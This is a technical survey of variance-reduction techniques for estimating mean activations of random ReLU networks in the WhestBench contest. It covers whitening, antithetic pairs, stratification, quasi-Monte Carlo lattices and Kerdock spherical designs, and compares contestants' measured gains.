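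Whitening requires at least as many pairs as the network has inputs, because otherwise $G$ is not invertible. A network of width 256 therefore needs at least 256 pairs, or 512 forward passes. Submission 324497 to WhestBench, described in *Variance reduction beats closure refinement*, falls back to plain antithetic pairs below that number, because a failed Cholesky factorisation would turn all its predictions for that network into zeros. In the contest's second phase, with width 1,024, the minimum is 2,048 passes. The entry in *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) used 4,038, about twice the minimum. At that ratio, the sample variance in different directions ranges from roughly 0.08 to 2.9, so whitening changes the inputs a great deal, and a large-sample result like Liu's is only a rough guide.

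**Bias.** Whitened inputs are not quite normal, and they depend on each other, so the estimate can be biased. The write-up of the width-1,024 entry makes no claim that its whitened sampler is unbiased. For these networks, however, the bias is easy to calculate. They have no additive constants, so doubling an input doubles every activation. Whitening leaves the direction of each input uniformly distributed and changes only its average length, which multiplies every estimate by

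$$\sqrt{\frac{m}{2}}\;\frac{\Gamma(m/2)}{\Gamma((m+1)/2)} \approx 1 + \frac{1}{4m}$$

on average, where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function. With 2,500 pairs, the estimates are 0.01% too high. That is a squared bias of about $10^{-8}$, several hundred times smaller than the MSE at that sample size, and dividing by the factor would remove it altogether.

Antithetic pairs are independent of one another, so the scatter of the pair averages still gives an error bar. Whitening makes every sampled input depend on all the others, so this calculation no longer works. Glasserman explains in the textbook chapter *Variance Reduction Techniques* that making samples depend on one another often makes the remaining error harder to estimate. Liu suggests estimating the formula above from the same samples, but this would fail here. A network with 256 inputs has 32,896 separate degree-2 coefficients, and at 10,000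 samples the noise in their estimated squares would add up to about three times the variance itself. It is safer to whiten several smaller batches independently and compare their averages.

### What the two methods gain at 32 layers

The write-up of submission 324497 tests the methods one at a time on the same 100 public networks of width 256 and depth 32. The last column is the MSE implied by the official score, which was computed on a partly different set of networks.

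| Sampler | Forward passes | MSE on the public networks | MSE implied by the official score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | 5,000 | $1.17 \times 10^{-5}$ | not submitted |
| Antithetic pairs | 5,000 | $8.81 \times 10^{-6}$ | $8.01 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| Antithetic pairs, whitened | 5,000 | $4.18 \times 10^{-6}$ | $3.85 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| Antithetic pairs, whitened | 10,000 | $2.42 \times 10^{-6}$ | $1.81 \times 10^{-6}$ |

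(Covariance propagation, the entrant's analytic baseline, had an MSE of $8.37 \times 10^{-5}$ on the public networks.)

Whitening probably accounts for nearly all of the real improvement in MSE, and pairing alone for very little. The measured MSE improved by a factor of 1.33 with pairing and a further 2.1 with whitening, but the plain Monte Carlo error appears to be high by chance. The variance per sample in networks of this shape is about 0.04, which predicts an MSE of about $8.1 \times 10^{-6}$ at 5,000 samples, and the measured value is 44% higher. The antithetic results in both columns are close to the MSE expected from plain sampling.

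Doubling the number of passes cut the MSE by a factor of 1.73 on the public networks and 2.13 in the official results. Both are within noise of the expected factor of 2.

amalgonim's tests give a similar picture. The last row below is a prediction from amalgonim's estimate of how the variance divides between Hermite degrees.

| Evidence | Gain from pairing alone | Gain from pairing and whitening |
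|---|---|---|
| Submission 324497, 100 public networks | 1.33 | 2.80 |
| Submission 324497, official scores | about 1.05 | about 2.2 |
| amalgonim, 24 networks, 6 repeats | 1.007 | not tested |
| amalgonim, 8 networks, 8 repeats | 0.82 | 2.02 |
| Predicted from the variance at each degree | 1.13 | 1.92 |

All of these gains are relative to plain sampling with the same number of forward passes. For the official scores, the plain figure comes from the grader's own Monte Carlo run. Tests on eight networks can easily be off by 10% or more, so the 0.82 is weak evidence that pairing does harm. A factor of about 2 for the combination is much better supported. *Private-Safe Structural Monte Carlo* also started from a whitened antithetic sampler, which scored $2.91 \times 10^{-7}$, almost the same as the $2.88 \times 10^{-7}$ of submission 324497. It then lowered this to $1.73 \times 10^{-7}$, mostly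 by skipping neurons that never fire and using faster matrix multiplication, which reduced the compute per sample.

Pairing helps more once whitening is in place. It helps when the odd part has more variance than the even part, and whitening shrinks the even part. When amalgonim added pairing last, to a sampler with whitening and two other corrections, the MSE improved by a factor of 1.27.

amalgonim also tried unpaired inputs, centred so that their average was exactly zero and then whitened. The MSE was 1.6 times that of the whitened pairs. The estimated variances at each degree predict a difference of only about 1.1. amalgonim's explanation is that pairing fixes the mean square of every first-layer neuron, since $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)^2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(-z)^2 = z^2$. That is itself a cancellation of odd degrees, though, so the prediction already includes it, and I don't think it accounts for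 the gap.

### Why the gain shrinks with depth

At the first layer, $x$ and $-x$ produce exactly opposite pre-activations. After the ReLU, no neuron is active for both, so the average product of their activations is zero, as it is for the entries of two independent inputs before they enter the network. In a very wide random network, the similarity of two inputs at one layer determines their similarity at the next. A mirrored pair is therefore exactly as similar after each layer as two independent inputs are one layer earlier. Independent inputs grow more alike with depth, so mirrored pairs do too.

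One layer's difference matters a lot in a shallow network and very little in a deep one. Applying the wide-network formula repeatedly gives these gains from pairing alone:

| Hidden layers | Correlation between the outputs at $x$ and $-x$ | Gain from pairing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.47 | 1.88 |
| 2 | −0.35 | 1.53 |
| 8 | −0.15 | 1.18 |
| 32 | −0.05 | 1.05 |

amalgonim measured a correlation of −0.049 in the contest's 32-layer networks.

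Whitening loses ground because the variance moves to degrees that it doesn't reach. With one hidden layer, even degrees from 4 up carry only 3% of the variance, so whitened pairs are about 15 times as efficient as plain sampling. amalgonim estimated the shares at 32 layers from eight networks:

- degree 1: 24.5%
- odd degrees from 3 up: 31.3%
- degree 2: 18.1%
- even degrees from 4 up: 26.1%

Whitened pairs leave the last group unchanged, and each pair takes two passes, so the gain is $1/(2 \times 0.261) = 1.92$. amalgonim had earlier estimated degree 2 at only 3.6%, because that estimate used the neurons with the highest variance instead of all 256. The ablation of submission 324497 shows the same trend within a single network, where whitening cut the MSE by a factor of 2.7 averaged over all layers but by 2.1 at the last layer.

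### Replacing part of the sample with an exact average

Sometimes part of a random calculation has an average that can be worked out exactly. Using that average in place of the random value is called Rao–Blackwellisation, or conditional Monte Carlo. The lecture slides *Efficiency-Improvement Techniques* justify it with the identity

$$\mathrm{Var}(U) = \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[U \mid V]\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(U \mid V)\big].$$

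Here $U$ is the original random output and $V$ is the part that is still sampled. Replacing $U$ by $\mathbb{E}[U \mid V]$ keeps the mean and removes the second term, so the variance can't rise.

Antithetic pairing is an example. For one neuron, let $V = |z|$. The sign of $z$ is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the conditional mean of $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ given $V$ is $|z|/2$. The identity becomes $0.341 = 0.091 + 0.250$, and averaging over the sign removes the 0.250. In a whole network, averaging over the sign of the input takes a second forward pass, so the variance per pass can still go up.

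Rescaling every input to the average length, about 15.98 for a 256-dimensional input, averages out the effect of length without an extra forward pass. A normal input's length is independent of its direction, and the output is proportional to the length, so the rescaled input gives the exact conditional mean of the output given the direction. amalgonim predicted a gain of 1.05 from rescaling and measured 1.044. Whitening already provides most of this gain because it fixes the average squared length.

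The mean activation of each first-layer neuron is also known exactly and equals $0.399\,\sigma$. amalgonim shifted the sampled first-layer activations so that their averages matched the exact values, then ran the remaining layers as usual. On 40 networks this reduced the MSE by a factor of 1.055. Because the later ReLUs are nonlinear, the shift introduces a small bias, which shrinks as $1/N$.

There is an exact formula for the first layer's second moments too. For two neurons whose pre-activations have correlation $\rho$,

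$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ReLU}(z_i)\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z_j)] = \frac{\sigma_i\sigma_j}{2\pi}\left(\sqrt{1-\rho^2} + \rho\left(\frac{\pi}{2} + \arcsin\rho\right)\right).$$

Forcing the sampled activations to match this as well gained another factor of 1.048 on 60 networks, but the extra calculations increased the compute counted in the contest by 5.4%. In a later test on a more developed sampler, the gain was a factor of 1.011, which is indistinguishable from no gain.

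These gains are small because the first layer contributes little to the final error. amalgonim replaced the sampled means at a chosen layer with the true ones, taken from the contest's reference values, and let the calculation continue. Doing this at the first layer reduced the final MSE by a factor of only 1.11. Most of the other layers each accounted for 2–4% of the error.

Larger gains would require exact averages deeper in the network. The pre-activations there are no longer exactly normal, so conditional means must be approximated and the identity above no longer guarantees an unbiased estimate. The "odd-state Rao–Blackwell" candidate extended this averaging to deeper layers. It cut the variance to 0.564 of the baseline but failed because of its squared bias of $2.56 \times 10^{-4}$, about three times the entire MSE of covariance propagation on networks of this shape. The same contestant's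 sampler in the four-point test, which showed no clear bias floor, corrects only the first layer exactly and makes a rough variance adjustment at the second.

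## Stratified sampling and quasi-Monte Carlo

Whitening adjusts random inputs after they are drawn. Stratified sampling and quasi-Monte Carlo instead spread the inputs evenly from the start. Stratified sampling divides the input space into regions and draws a fixed number of inputs from each, while quasi-Monte Carlo replaces random inputs with a carefully arranged set of points. Both work very well in one dimension. On WhestBench's 32-layer networks, whose inputs have 256 dimensions, they typically gain a factor of 1.4 to 2 over plain sampling, and whitening alone gains about as much.

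### Stratified sampling

Divide the possible inputs into regions that don't overlap, called strata, and let $p_j$ be the known probability that a random input falls in stratum $j$. Draw $N_j$ inputs from each stratum, run the network on them, and combine the strata's average outputs $\bar{f}_j$:

$$\hat{\mu} = \sum_j p_j \bar{f}_j.$$

This estimate is unbiased, because each $\bar{f}_j$ is unbiased for its own stratum and the weights are exact. To see what it gains, let $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j^2$ be the mean and variance of the output within stratum $j$, and $\mu$ the overall mean. The law of total variance, the identity behind Rao–Blackwellisation, splits the variance of a plain sample into two parts:

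$$\mathrm{Var}(f) = \underbrace{\sum_j p_j\sigma_j^2}_{\text{within strata}} + \underbrace{\sum_j p_j(\mu_j - \mu)^2}_{\text{between strata}}.$$

In plain Monte Carlo, the number of inputs that land in each stratum is random, and this randomness causes the between-strata part of the variance. Proportional allocation removes it by fixing these numbers at $N_j = p_j N$. The variance of the estimate is then $\frac{1}{N}\sum_j p_j\sigma_j^2$, which is never more than that of plain Monte Carlo.

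Neyman allocation draws more inputs from strata where the output varies more. It sets $N_j$ proportional to $p_j\sigma_j$, which minimises the variance for a given $N$. The minimum variance is $\frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_j p_j\sigma_j\right)^2$.

Take a single ReLU neuron with a standard normal pre-activation $z$, and cut its range at zero. Below zero the output is always 0, so $\sigma_1 = 0$. Above zero the output is $z$ itself, with variance $\sigma_2^2 = 1 - 2/\pi = 0.363$. Proportional allocation therefore has a variance per sample of $0.363/2 = 0.182$, compared with 0.341 for plain sampling. Neyman allocation puts every sample above zero and has $(0.603/2)^2 = 0.091$. More strata help a great deal:

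| Equally likely strata | Allocation | Variance per sample | Gain over plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (plain sampling) | 0.341 | 1 |
| 2 | proportional | 0.182 | 1.88 |
| 2 | Neyman | 0.091 | 3.75 |
| 10 | proportional | 0.0205 | 17 |
| 10 | Neyman | 0.0061 | 56 |

With ten strata and proportional allocation, 83% of the remaining variance comes from the top tenth of the distribution, which has no upper bound. Neyman allocation puts just over half of the samples there.

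Neyman allocation is harder to use on a network. The $\sigma_j$ are unknown, so they have to be estimated from a pilot run, and a stratum that looks constant in the pilot might still vary. The 256 output neurons also have different $\sigma_j$, so no single allocation is best for all of them.

### Why a full grid is impossible

Even the coarsest grid that splits all 256 inputs, with one cut per input at zero, has $2^{256} \approx 10^{77}$ strata. The compute budget in WhestBench's first phase allows about 65,000 samples, which is enough for about one per stratum if the grid splits only 16 of the inputs.

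Cutting each of 16 inputs in half removes only about 1% of the variance. In amalgonim's measurements at 32 layers, degree 1 accounts for 24.5% of the variance. The inputs of a random network are statistically alike, so 16 of the 256 contribute about a sixteenth of that. Cutting a normal variable in half removes $2/\pi \approx 64\%$ of the variance of a linear function, which brings the reduction to about 1%. Combinations of the 16 inputs add a negligible amount.

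Stratifying instead along a few well-chosen directions would miss much of the sensitivity of these networks, which is spread over many directions. amalgonim measured how strongly the final activations respond to small changes of the input in every direction. The 35 most important directions account for half of the squared sensitivity, and the top 117 account for 90%.

### Latin hypercube sampling

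Latin hypercube sampling stratifies every input at once, but only one at a time. To draw $N$ samples:

1. Divide the range of each input into $N$ equally likely intervals.
2. For each input separately, put the $N$ intervals in a random order.
3. Build sample $k$ by drawing a value from the $k$-th interval in each input's list.

Every interval of every input then contains exactly one sample. For large $N$, this removes nearly all the variance from the network's additive part, which is its best approximation of the form $g_1(x_1) + g_2(x_2) + \cdots$. It doesn't remove the variance from interactions between inputs. In the Hermite expansion, the reduction applies to all the degree-1 terms, but at degree 2 it applies only to the 256 squares $x_i^2 - 1$ and not to the 32,640 products $x_i x_j$.

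The formula for very wide networks gives a rough prediction of the gain. It puts about 30% of the variance at degree 1 after eight hidden layers, so removing that part should reduce the variance by a factor of $1/(1-0.30) = 1.43$. The contestant hyojun_kwon measured 1.53 with 4,096 samples, as described in *Competing with Sampling by Moment Propagation* (2026). At 32 layers, 24.5% of the variance is at degree 1, and removing it should give a factor of 1.32. Latin hypercube sampling also keeps the average squared length of the inputs almost exact, which contributes another factor of about 1.05, so the total predicted gain at 32 layers is about 1.4.

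hyojun_kwon at first measured a gain of only 1.02 at 32 layers, and concluded that no way of stratifying the inputs survives that much depth. That test used a single random seed. A repeat with 20 new seeds and 36 draws per seed put the gain at about 1.4, and hyojun_kwon withdrew the general claim. (amalgonim measured 1.14, in a smaller test.)

The claim does hold for hyojun_kwon's complete estimator, a hybrid that also uses the activations of a middle layer as a control variate. Replacing independent inputs with a Latin hypercube changed its error by a statistically insignificant 1.4%, because the control variate had already removed most of the variance that stratification would have removed. So depth reduces the gain from stratifying the inputs, but overlap with another method eliminates it.

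### Quasi-Monte Carlo

Quasi-Monte Carlo methods choose points in the unit cube $[0,1)^d$, where $d$ is the number of inputs, and then convert them to normal inputs. The conversion applies the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function to each coordinate:

$$x_j = \Phi^{-1}(u_j).$$

If $u_j$ is uniform on $[0,1)$, then $x_j$ is standard normal. In WhestBench, this conversion takes 166 FLOPs per input, about 1% of the compute for a forward pass through a 32-layer network.

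Discrepancy measures how evenly the points fill the cube. For each box with one corner at the origin and the opposite corner at $t$, compare the fraction of the points inside with the volume of the box. The star discrepancy is the largest difference:

$$D_N^* = \sup_{t \in [0,1]^d}\left|\frac{\#\{k : u_k \in [0,t)\}}{N} - \prod_{j=1}^d t_j\right|.$$

The Koksma–Hlawka inequality turns this into a bound on the error. If $g(u)$ is the network's output as a function of the cube coordinates,

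$$\left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^N g(u_k) - \int g(u)\,du\right| \le V(g)\,D_N^*,$$

where $V(g)$ is the Hardy–Krause variation, a measure of how much $g$ rises and falls across the cube. Well-constructed point sets have a discrepancy of order $(\log N)^d/N$. When $d$ is small, the error therefore falls almost as fast as $1/N$, compared with $1/\sqrt{N}$ for random sampling.

With 256 inputs, the bound is useless. For $N$ = 65,000, $(\log N)^{256}/N$ is about $10^{263}$, and it keeps growing until $N$ passes $e^{256} \approx 10^{111}$. The variation is also infinite here, because $\Phi^{-1}(u)$ goes to infinity as $u$ approaches 0 or 1 and the network's output grows with its input. *Multilevel randomized quasi-Monte Carlo estimator for nested integration* (2024) describes the same problem for integrands with singularities in general. An infinite bound gives no information about the size of the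 error, which may still be small.

### Effective dimension

Quasi-Monte Carlo often works in hundreds of dimensions all the same, and the usual explanation is that the function has a low effective dimension. This can mean either of two things:

- **Few inputs matter.** The function depends mostly on a handful of inputs, and the best-spread coordinates of the point set can go to those.
- **Few inputs interact.** The function is close to a sum of pieces that each involve only one, two or three inputs. The points then only need to be well spread when viewed in a few coordinates at a time.

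Random networks don't have a few dominant inputs. hyojun_kwon used Sobol points, a standard quasi-Monte Carlo construction, for only 128 of the 256 inputs, and this did worse than a Latin hypercube on all 256. amalgonim rotated a lattice, another standard construction, to align its coordinates with the directions that had the strongest average effect on the output. The gain over plain sampling fell from 1.45 to 1.39 or 1.24, depending on the choice of directions. Reordering the inputs made no measurable difference.

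Shallow networks have few interactions between inputs. A term of Hermite degree $k$ involves at most $k$ inputs, and with one hidden layer, terms of degrees 1 and 2 account for 97% of the variance. At 32 layers, terms of degree 3 or higher account for 57%. There are millions of possible combinations of three inputs, and 65,000 points can't be evenly spread in all of them.

### Sobol points and lattices

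Sobol points use binary fractions to fill boxes evenly. In two dimensions the first four are $(0, 0)$, $(0.5, 0.5)$, $(0.75, 0.25)$ and $(0.25, 0.75)$. Each quarter of each axis contains one point, and so does each of the four squares with side 0.5. Later points fill finer boxes in the same way. With 256 inputs, the points cover each input evenly and many pairs reasonably well, but they are far too few to cover larger combinations.

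A rank-1 lattice takes equal steps in one direction and wraps around at the edges of the cube:

$$u_k = \mathrm{frac}\left(\frac{k\,g}{N}\right), \qquad k = 0, \dots, N-1.$$

Here $\mathrm{frac}$ keeps the fractional part of each coordinate, and $g$ is a vector of whole numbers called the generator. With $N = 5$ and $g = (1, 2)$, the points are $(0, 0)$, $(0.2, 0.4)$, $(0.4, 0.8)$, $(0.6, 0.2)$ and $(0.8, 0.6)$. A Korobov lattice builds the generator from one number $a$, as $g = (1, a, a^2, \dots)$ modulo $N$. Kiraz's WhestBench entry uses a similar construction whose steps are the square roots of the first 256 primes ($\sqrt{2}, \sqrt{3}, \sqrt{5}, \dots$), and this construction doesn't require fixing $N$ in advance. An earlier forum post, *Unbiased randomized-QMC + Rao-Blackwell for post-ReLU activation means*, introduced it to the contest.

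Lattices work best on functions that take the same value at opposite faces of the cube. The tent transform, $u \to 1 - |2u - 1|$, folds each coordinate so that the function meets this condition. In one of amalgonim's tests on eight networks, it raised a lattice's gain over plain sampling from 1.39 to 1.63.

### What randomisation adds

A fixed set of points gives the same estimate every time, with an unknown bias and no error bar. Randomised quasi-Monte Carlo solves both problems by moving the whole set at random while preserving its even spacing.

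A single random shift makes the lattice estimate unbiased. We draw $\Delta$ uniformly from the cube, add it to every point, and wrap around at the edges. Each shifted point is then uniform on the cube by itself, so each $x_k$ has exactly the right normal distribution, and the average of the outputs is unbiased. The points still depend on each other, and this dependence reduces the variance. Scrambling does the same for Sobol points. It swaps the two halves of each axis at random, then the two quarters within each half, and so on. Each box of the original construction keeps its share of the points.

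Repeating the calculation with $r$ independent shifts gives an error bar from the scatter of the $r$ answers. Nakayama, Tuffin and L'Ecuyer study how many points and how many repetitions make the resulting confidence intervals valid. But each repetition gets only a fraction of the points. On three networks, amalgonim found that replacing a lattice of 3,167 points with two of about half the size raised the MSE by roughly 40%, and using four raised it by 30%. Part of this increase may come from whitening, which amalgonim applied to each lattice separately and which works less well on smaller sets.

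### Measured gains at different depths

Wu and colleagues tested SciPy's implementation of scrambled Sobol points on networks of width 256 with 2, 4 and 8 hidden layers. The gain over plain sampling was a factor of about 1 to 10, compared with about 1,000 for their best analytic estimators with 2 hidden layers and 10 to 100 with 4. With 8 hidden layers, analytic estimators that tracked cumulants up to order 4 did worse than plain sampling.

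As a simple benchmark for these results, the predictions below give the gains from completely removing the Hermite terms of degree 1, or of degrees 1 and 2. They come from the wide-network formula for up to 8 layers and from amalgonim's measured variances for 32 layers.

| Hidden layers | Predicted, degree 1 removed | Predicted, degrees 1 and 2 removed | Measured for quasi-Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|
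| 2 | 2.5 | 7.6 | within Wu and colleagues' range of 1–10 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 3.4 | within Wu and colleagues' range of 1–10 |
| 8 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 2.21 (Sobol, hyojun_kwon) |
| 32 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.6–1.9 (lattice), 1.9 (Sobol), both amalgonim |

The gains measured at 8 and 32 layers are close to those expected from a point set that is exact for degrees 1 and 2 and no better than random sampling for higher degrees. This would also explain the range of gains that Wu and colleagues found, with the largest in the shallowest networks.

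The figures at 32 layers come from 40 networks with five randomisations each, at 32,768 and 65,536 points. Other contestants' results are similar. jamesrahenry reports figures from another team that imply a gain of 1.70 for scrambled Sobol points combined with their mirror images.

The main advantage of quasi-Monte Carlo in low dimensions is that its MSE falls faster than $1/N$. At 32 layers, that advantage has mostly disappeared, and quasi-Monte Carlo gains little more than a constant factor. Between 2,048 and 32,768 points, amalgonim's fitted rates were $N^{-1.00}$ for a lattice and $N^{-1.08}$ for Sobol points, a difference smaller than the noise. amalgonim also tried interlaced Sobol points, which converge much faster on smooth functions. Their MSE was 1.36 times that of the lattice at the lowest order of interlacing and 1.60 times at the next. A ReLU network has a kink wherever a neuron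 switches on, so it lacks the smoothness that interlaced points rely on.

### The priced ladder

amalgonim built a lattice sampler out of several variance-reduction methods and then measured what each contributed. Every sampler in this comparison ran 6,178 forward passes on each of 24 networks, with six random shifts. The last three rows are cumulative.

| Sampler | Average MSE | Gain over plain sampling |
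|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | $8.76 \times 10^{-6}$ | 1.00 |
| Antithetic pairs | $8.89 \times 10^{-6}$ | 1.007 |
| Shifted lattice with tent transform | $3.66 \times 10^{-6}$ | 1.73 |
| + antithetic pairs | $4.86 \times 10^{-6}$ | 1.46 |
| + whitening | $3.72 \times 10^{-6}$ | 1.72 |
| + exact first-layer means | $3.62 \times 10^{-6}$ | 1.76 |

(amalgonim calculated the gains network by network, so they don't match the ratios of the average MSEs, which depend heavily on a few difficult networks.)

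The lattice accounts for almost all of the gain, and later additions raised the total only from 1.73 to 1.76. jamesrahenry's survey of the contest's methods lists separate gains of 1.73 for the lattice, 1.05 for whitening and 1.055 for exact first-layer means. Multiplying these would give 1.92, which is more than the total of 1.76. amalgonim measured the two smaller gains in separate tests on 40 networks, adding each correction to a sampler that already used a lattice, so they don't show how much the corrections would gain on independent inputs.

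### Mirrored points and the choice of generator

Adding antithetic pairs made both amalgonim's and Kiraz's lattices worse. In Kiraz's test, which used 27,000 points rather than the final entry's 20,000, replacing half of the points with mirror images of the other half raised the MSE from $8.49 \times 10^{-7}$ to $1.09 \times 10^{-6}$, an increase of 28%. Mirroring halves the number of distinct lattice points, and the lattice already removes the degree-1 terms, which are a large part of what mirroring would cancel.

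In theory, the two effects nearly balance. If a lattice removes degrees 1 and 2, the odd degrees from 3 up account for 31.3% of the original variance and the even degrees from 4 up account for 26.1%. Pairing removes the odd part but takes two passes per pair, so it could gain at most a factor of $(31.3 + 26.1)/(2 \times 26.1) = 1.10$, before allowing for the smaller lattice. amalgonim's larger test on 40 networks accordingly gave mixed results. Pairing improved the lattice's gain from 1.64 to 1.74 at 32,768 points but reduced it from 1.87 to 1.61 at 65,536. It slightly improved Sobol points at both sizes.

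The choice of generator can matter more. At 20,000 points, Kiraz replaced the square roots of primes with a generator based on a generalised golden ratio, and the MSE rose from $1.06 \times 10^{-6}$ to $2.09 \times 10^{-6}$. Plain sampling would have an MSE of about $2.0 \times 10^{-6}$ at that sample count, so the lattice with the new generator was no better than plain sampling.

A bad generator can make a lattice much less accurate than random sampling. amalgonim ran a Korobov lattice with $N$ = 32,767 and got an MSE more than six times that of independent inputs. Because $N = 7 \times 31 \times 151$, the powers of any multiplier $a$ repeat after at most 150 terms. Many of the network's 256 inputs therefore shared a generator entry with another input and differed from it only by a constant shift, which made them strongly dependent. A prime $N$ allows much longer cycles, though the multiplier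 still needs checking.

Once a generator avoids such defects, further searching seems to gain nothing. amalgonim ranked 320 multipliers on four networks, and the best had an MSE 1.58 times lower than that of the default, $a = 17$. On four new networks, however, the default did slightly better than the search's winners. Generators from a standard optimisation method also tied with the default, possibly because that method assumes that some inputs matter more than others. Rounding also limited the search's effect. amalgonim later found that 32-bit arithmetic had displaced about three quarters of the coordinates in the submitted sampler, so its points no longer formed a true lattice.

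### Why the gains overlap

Whichever of whitening and the lattice was added first produced nearly all the gain, so whitening looks almost worthless in the ladder, where it came second. amalgonim later tested the other order on eight networks. Whitening independent inputs gained a factor of $2.00 \pm 0.32$, and then replacing the whitened inputs with a whitened lattice gave a further factor of $0.97 \pm 0.07$, which is no gain. The entry in *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* also gained its factor of about 2 without a lattice.

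This happens because both methods mostly remove the same variance. Whitened pairs have no sampling error at degrees 1 and 2, and a good lattice has very little, because its evenly spread points have nearly the right mean and covariance. At 32 layers, degrees 1 and 2 together account for 42.6% of the variance, so removing them gains a factor of $1/(1 - 0.426) = 1.74$. A second method that targets the same two degrees has nothing left to remove. Multiplying the gains would predict a factor of $1.74^2 = 3.0$, but that counts the same 42.6% twice.

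Combining another method with a lattice or whitening reduces the error further only if that method acts at degree 3 and above, where neither helps much. Compute savings, such as the switch to 32-bit numbers, reduce the compute per sample rather than the variance, so they multiply the gain from any point set.

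## Fixed sets of directions on the sphere

Whitening and lattices both remove most of the sampling error at Hermite degrees 1 and 2. A well-chosen set of 66,048 directions removes it at every degree up to 5. On WhestBench's 32-layer networks, using such a set makes a forward pass about 2.3 times as efficient as a plain sample. Several of the best-scoring documented entries in the contest's first phase used one.

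### Separating length from direction

The output of the contest networks is proportional to the input's length, which for a normal input is independent of its direction. Write the input as $x = ru$, where $r$ is its length and $u$ is its direction, a vector of length 1. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[M(X)] = \mathbb{E}[r]\;\mathbb{E}[M(u)].$$

The first factor has a closed form. The density of the length is proportional to $r^{n-1}e^{-r^2/2}$, where $r^{n-1}$ comes from the surface area of a sphere of radius $r$. Its mean is

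$$\mathbb{E}[r] = \frac{\int_0^\infty r^n e^{-r^2/2}\,dr}{\int_0^\infty r^{n-1}e^{-r^2/2}\,dr} = \sqrt{2}\;\frac{\Gamma\left(\frac{n+1}{2}\right)}{\Gamma\left(\frac{n}{2}\right)},$$

which is 15.98438 for $n = 256$.

Giving every input this length gained only about 4% in amalgonim's test. It helps more by turning the problem into an average over a sphere, for which mathematicians have constructed very good sets of points. The output of a network with biases (constants added to the pre-activations) doesn't scale with its input, so length and direction can't be separated this way.

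### Spherical designs and mutually unbiased bases

A finite set of directions is a spherical $t$-design if averaging any polynomial of degree $t$ or less over the set gives the same answer as averaging it over the whole sphere.

The 256 coordinate axes and their opposites form a 3-design with 512 directions. Odd polynomials cancel between opposite directions, and the averages of $u_i^2$ and $u_iu_j$ (for $i \neq j$) are $1/256$ and zero, which match their averages over the sphere. The set is inaccurate at degree 4, where the average of $u_1^4$ is $1/256$, or 86 times the true value of $3/(256 \times 258)$.

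Adding more bases corrects this. An orthonormal basis is a set of $n$ perpendicular directions, such as the coordinate axes. Two orthonormal bases are mutually unbiased if every direction $u$ in one and every direction $v$ in the other satisfy

$$|\langle u, v\rangle| = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

In the plane, the two axes and the two diagonals form a pair of mutually unbiased bases. *Mutually unbiased bases* (2024) defines them for complex vectors, which allow up to $n+1$ such bases in dimension $n$. Real vectors allow at most $n/2 + 1$ when $n$ is a power of 4, so the maximum in dimension 256 is 129. Each basis has 256 directions, so the 129 bases and their opposites give $129 \times 256 \times 2 = 66{,}048$ directions.

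The average of $u_1^4$ is now exact. Ignoring opposites, the basis that contains the first axis contributes 1 to the sum. In each of the other 128 bases, all 256 directions have $u_1 = \pm 1/16$, so the basis contributes $256/16^4 = 1/256$. The total is 1.5, and dividing by the 33,024 directions gives $3/66{,}048 = 3/(256 \times 258)$, which is the average over the sphere. The same holds for every other polynomial of degree 4, and degree-5 terms cancel between opposite directions, so the set is a 5-design. With opposites included, it has 66,048 directions, close to the minimum of 65,792 for a 5-design made of opposite pairs, according to *A Provably Near-Optimal Spherical-Cubature Estimator for Mean Activations* by the contestant skibidi toilet (2026).

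### The Kerdock construction

One of the 129 bases consists of the coordinate axes. The others come from the Walsh–Hadamard matrix $H$, a $256 \times 256$ matrix of $\pm1$ entries with perpendicular rows. Repeated doubling builds it, starting from the single number 1:

$$H_{2m} = \begin{pmatrix} H_m & H_m \\ H_m & -H_m \end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying each row of $H$ entry by entry by a pattern $c$ of 256 signs, then dividing by 16, gives an orthonormal basis for any $c$, but two arbitrary patterns don't usually give mutually unbiased bases. The Kerdock code, an error-correcting code, supplies 128 patterns whose bases are all mutually unbiased. The resulting set has 66,048 points, and *Optimality of spherical codes via exact semidefinite programming bounds* (2024) proves that no set of the same size on the sphere in this dimension has a larger minimum distance between its points.

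The opposite directions are essential here, although mirroring independent inputs helps little at this depth. In the standard construction, each of the 32,768 directions built from $H$ has $+1/16$ as its first entry, so without their opposites they all lie in the same half of the sphere. The contestant ely2sh (2026) found in *The missing basis was not the mechanism* that removing the opposites made the product of error and compute 119 times larger.

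The structure of $H$ also reduces the computation in the first layer. Running one basis through this layer means flipping the signs of some rows of the weight matrix and then multiplying by $H$. The fast Walsh–Hadamard transform does this multiplication in eight stages, one for each doubling. Each stage replaces pairs of numbers $(a, b)$ with $(a+b, a-b)$. This takes $8n^2$ operations per basis, about 64 times fewer than the $n^2(2n-1)$ of an ordinary matrix product. The coordinate basis needs no matrix multiplication, because its pre-activations are the rescaled rows of the weight matrix. A second transform gives the opposite directions' pre-activations in the second layer.

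These savings add up to less than 5% of the work in a 32-layer network, but the fast first layer kept the estimator in skye_nygaard's *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (2026) within the Phase 1 budget. Its 66,048 forward passes used 98.9% of the budget, and would have exceeded it by about 2% with ordinary matrix products throughout. A faster algorithm for the remaining matrix products then lowered the usage to 64% without changing the MSE, a saving that doesn't depend on the choice of directions.

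### How different sets compare

Team Puffi, in *The ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, compared six sets of inputs on 50 networks at about the same compute. ely2sh ran a similar comparison on 200 networks not used in development, with 16 random rotations of each set. Both columns give MSE relative to 128 Kerdock bases, so lower is better.

| Inputs | Team Puffi | ely2sh |
|---|---|---|
| Independent normal inputs | 2.36 | not tested |
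| Sobol points with their mirror images | 1.39 | not tested |
| Sobol points mapped to the sphere | not tested | 1.36 |
| Randomly rotated simplex | 1.35 | not tested |
| Independent random orthonormal bases | not tested | 1.29 |
| Walsh–Hadamard bases with random signs | 1.02 | 1.29 |
| 128 Kerdock bases | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All 129 bases | 0.81 | 0.99 |

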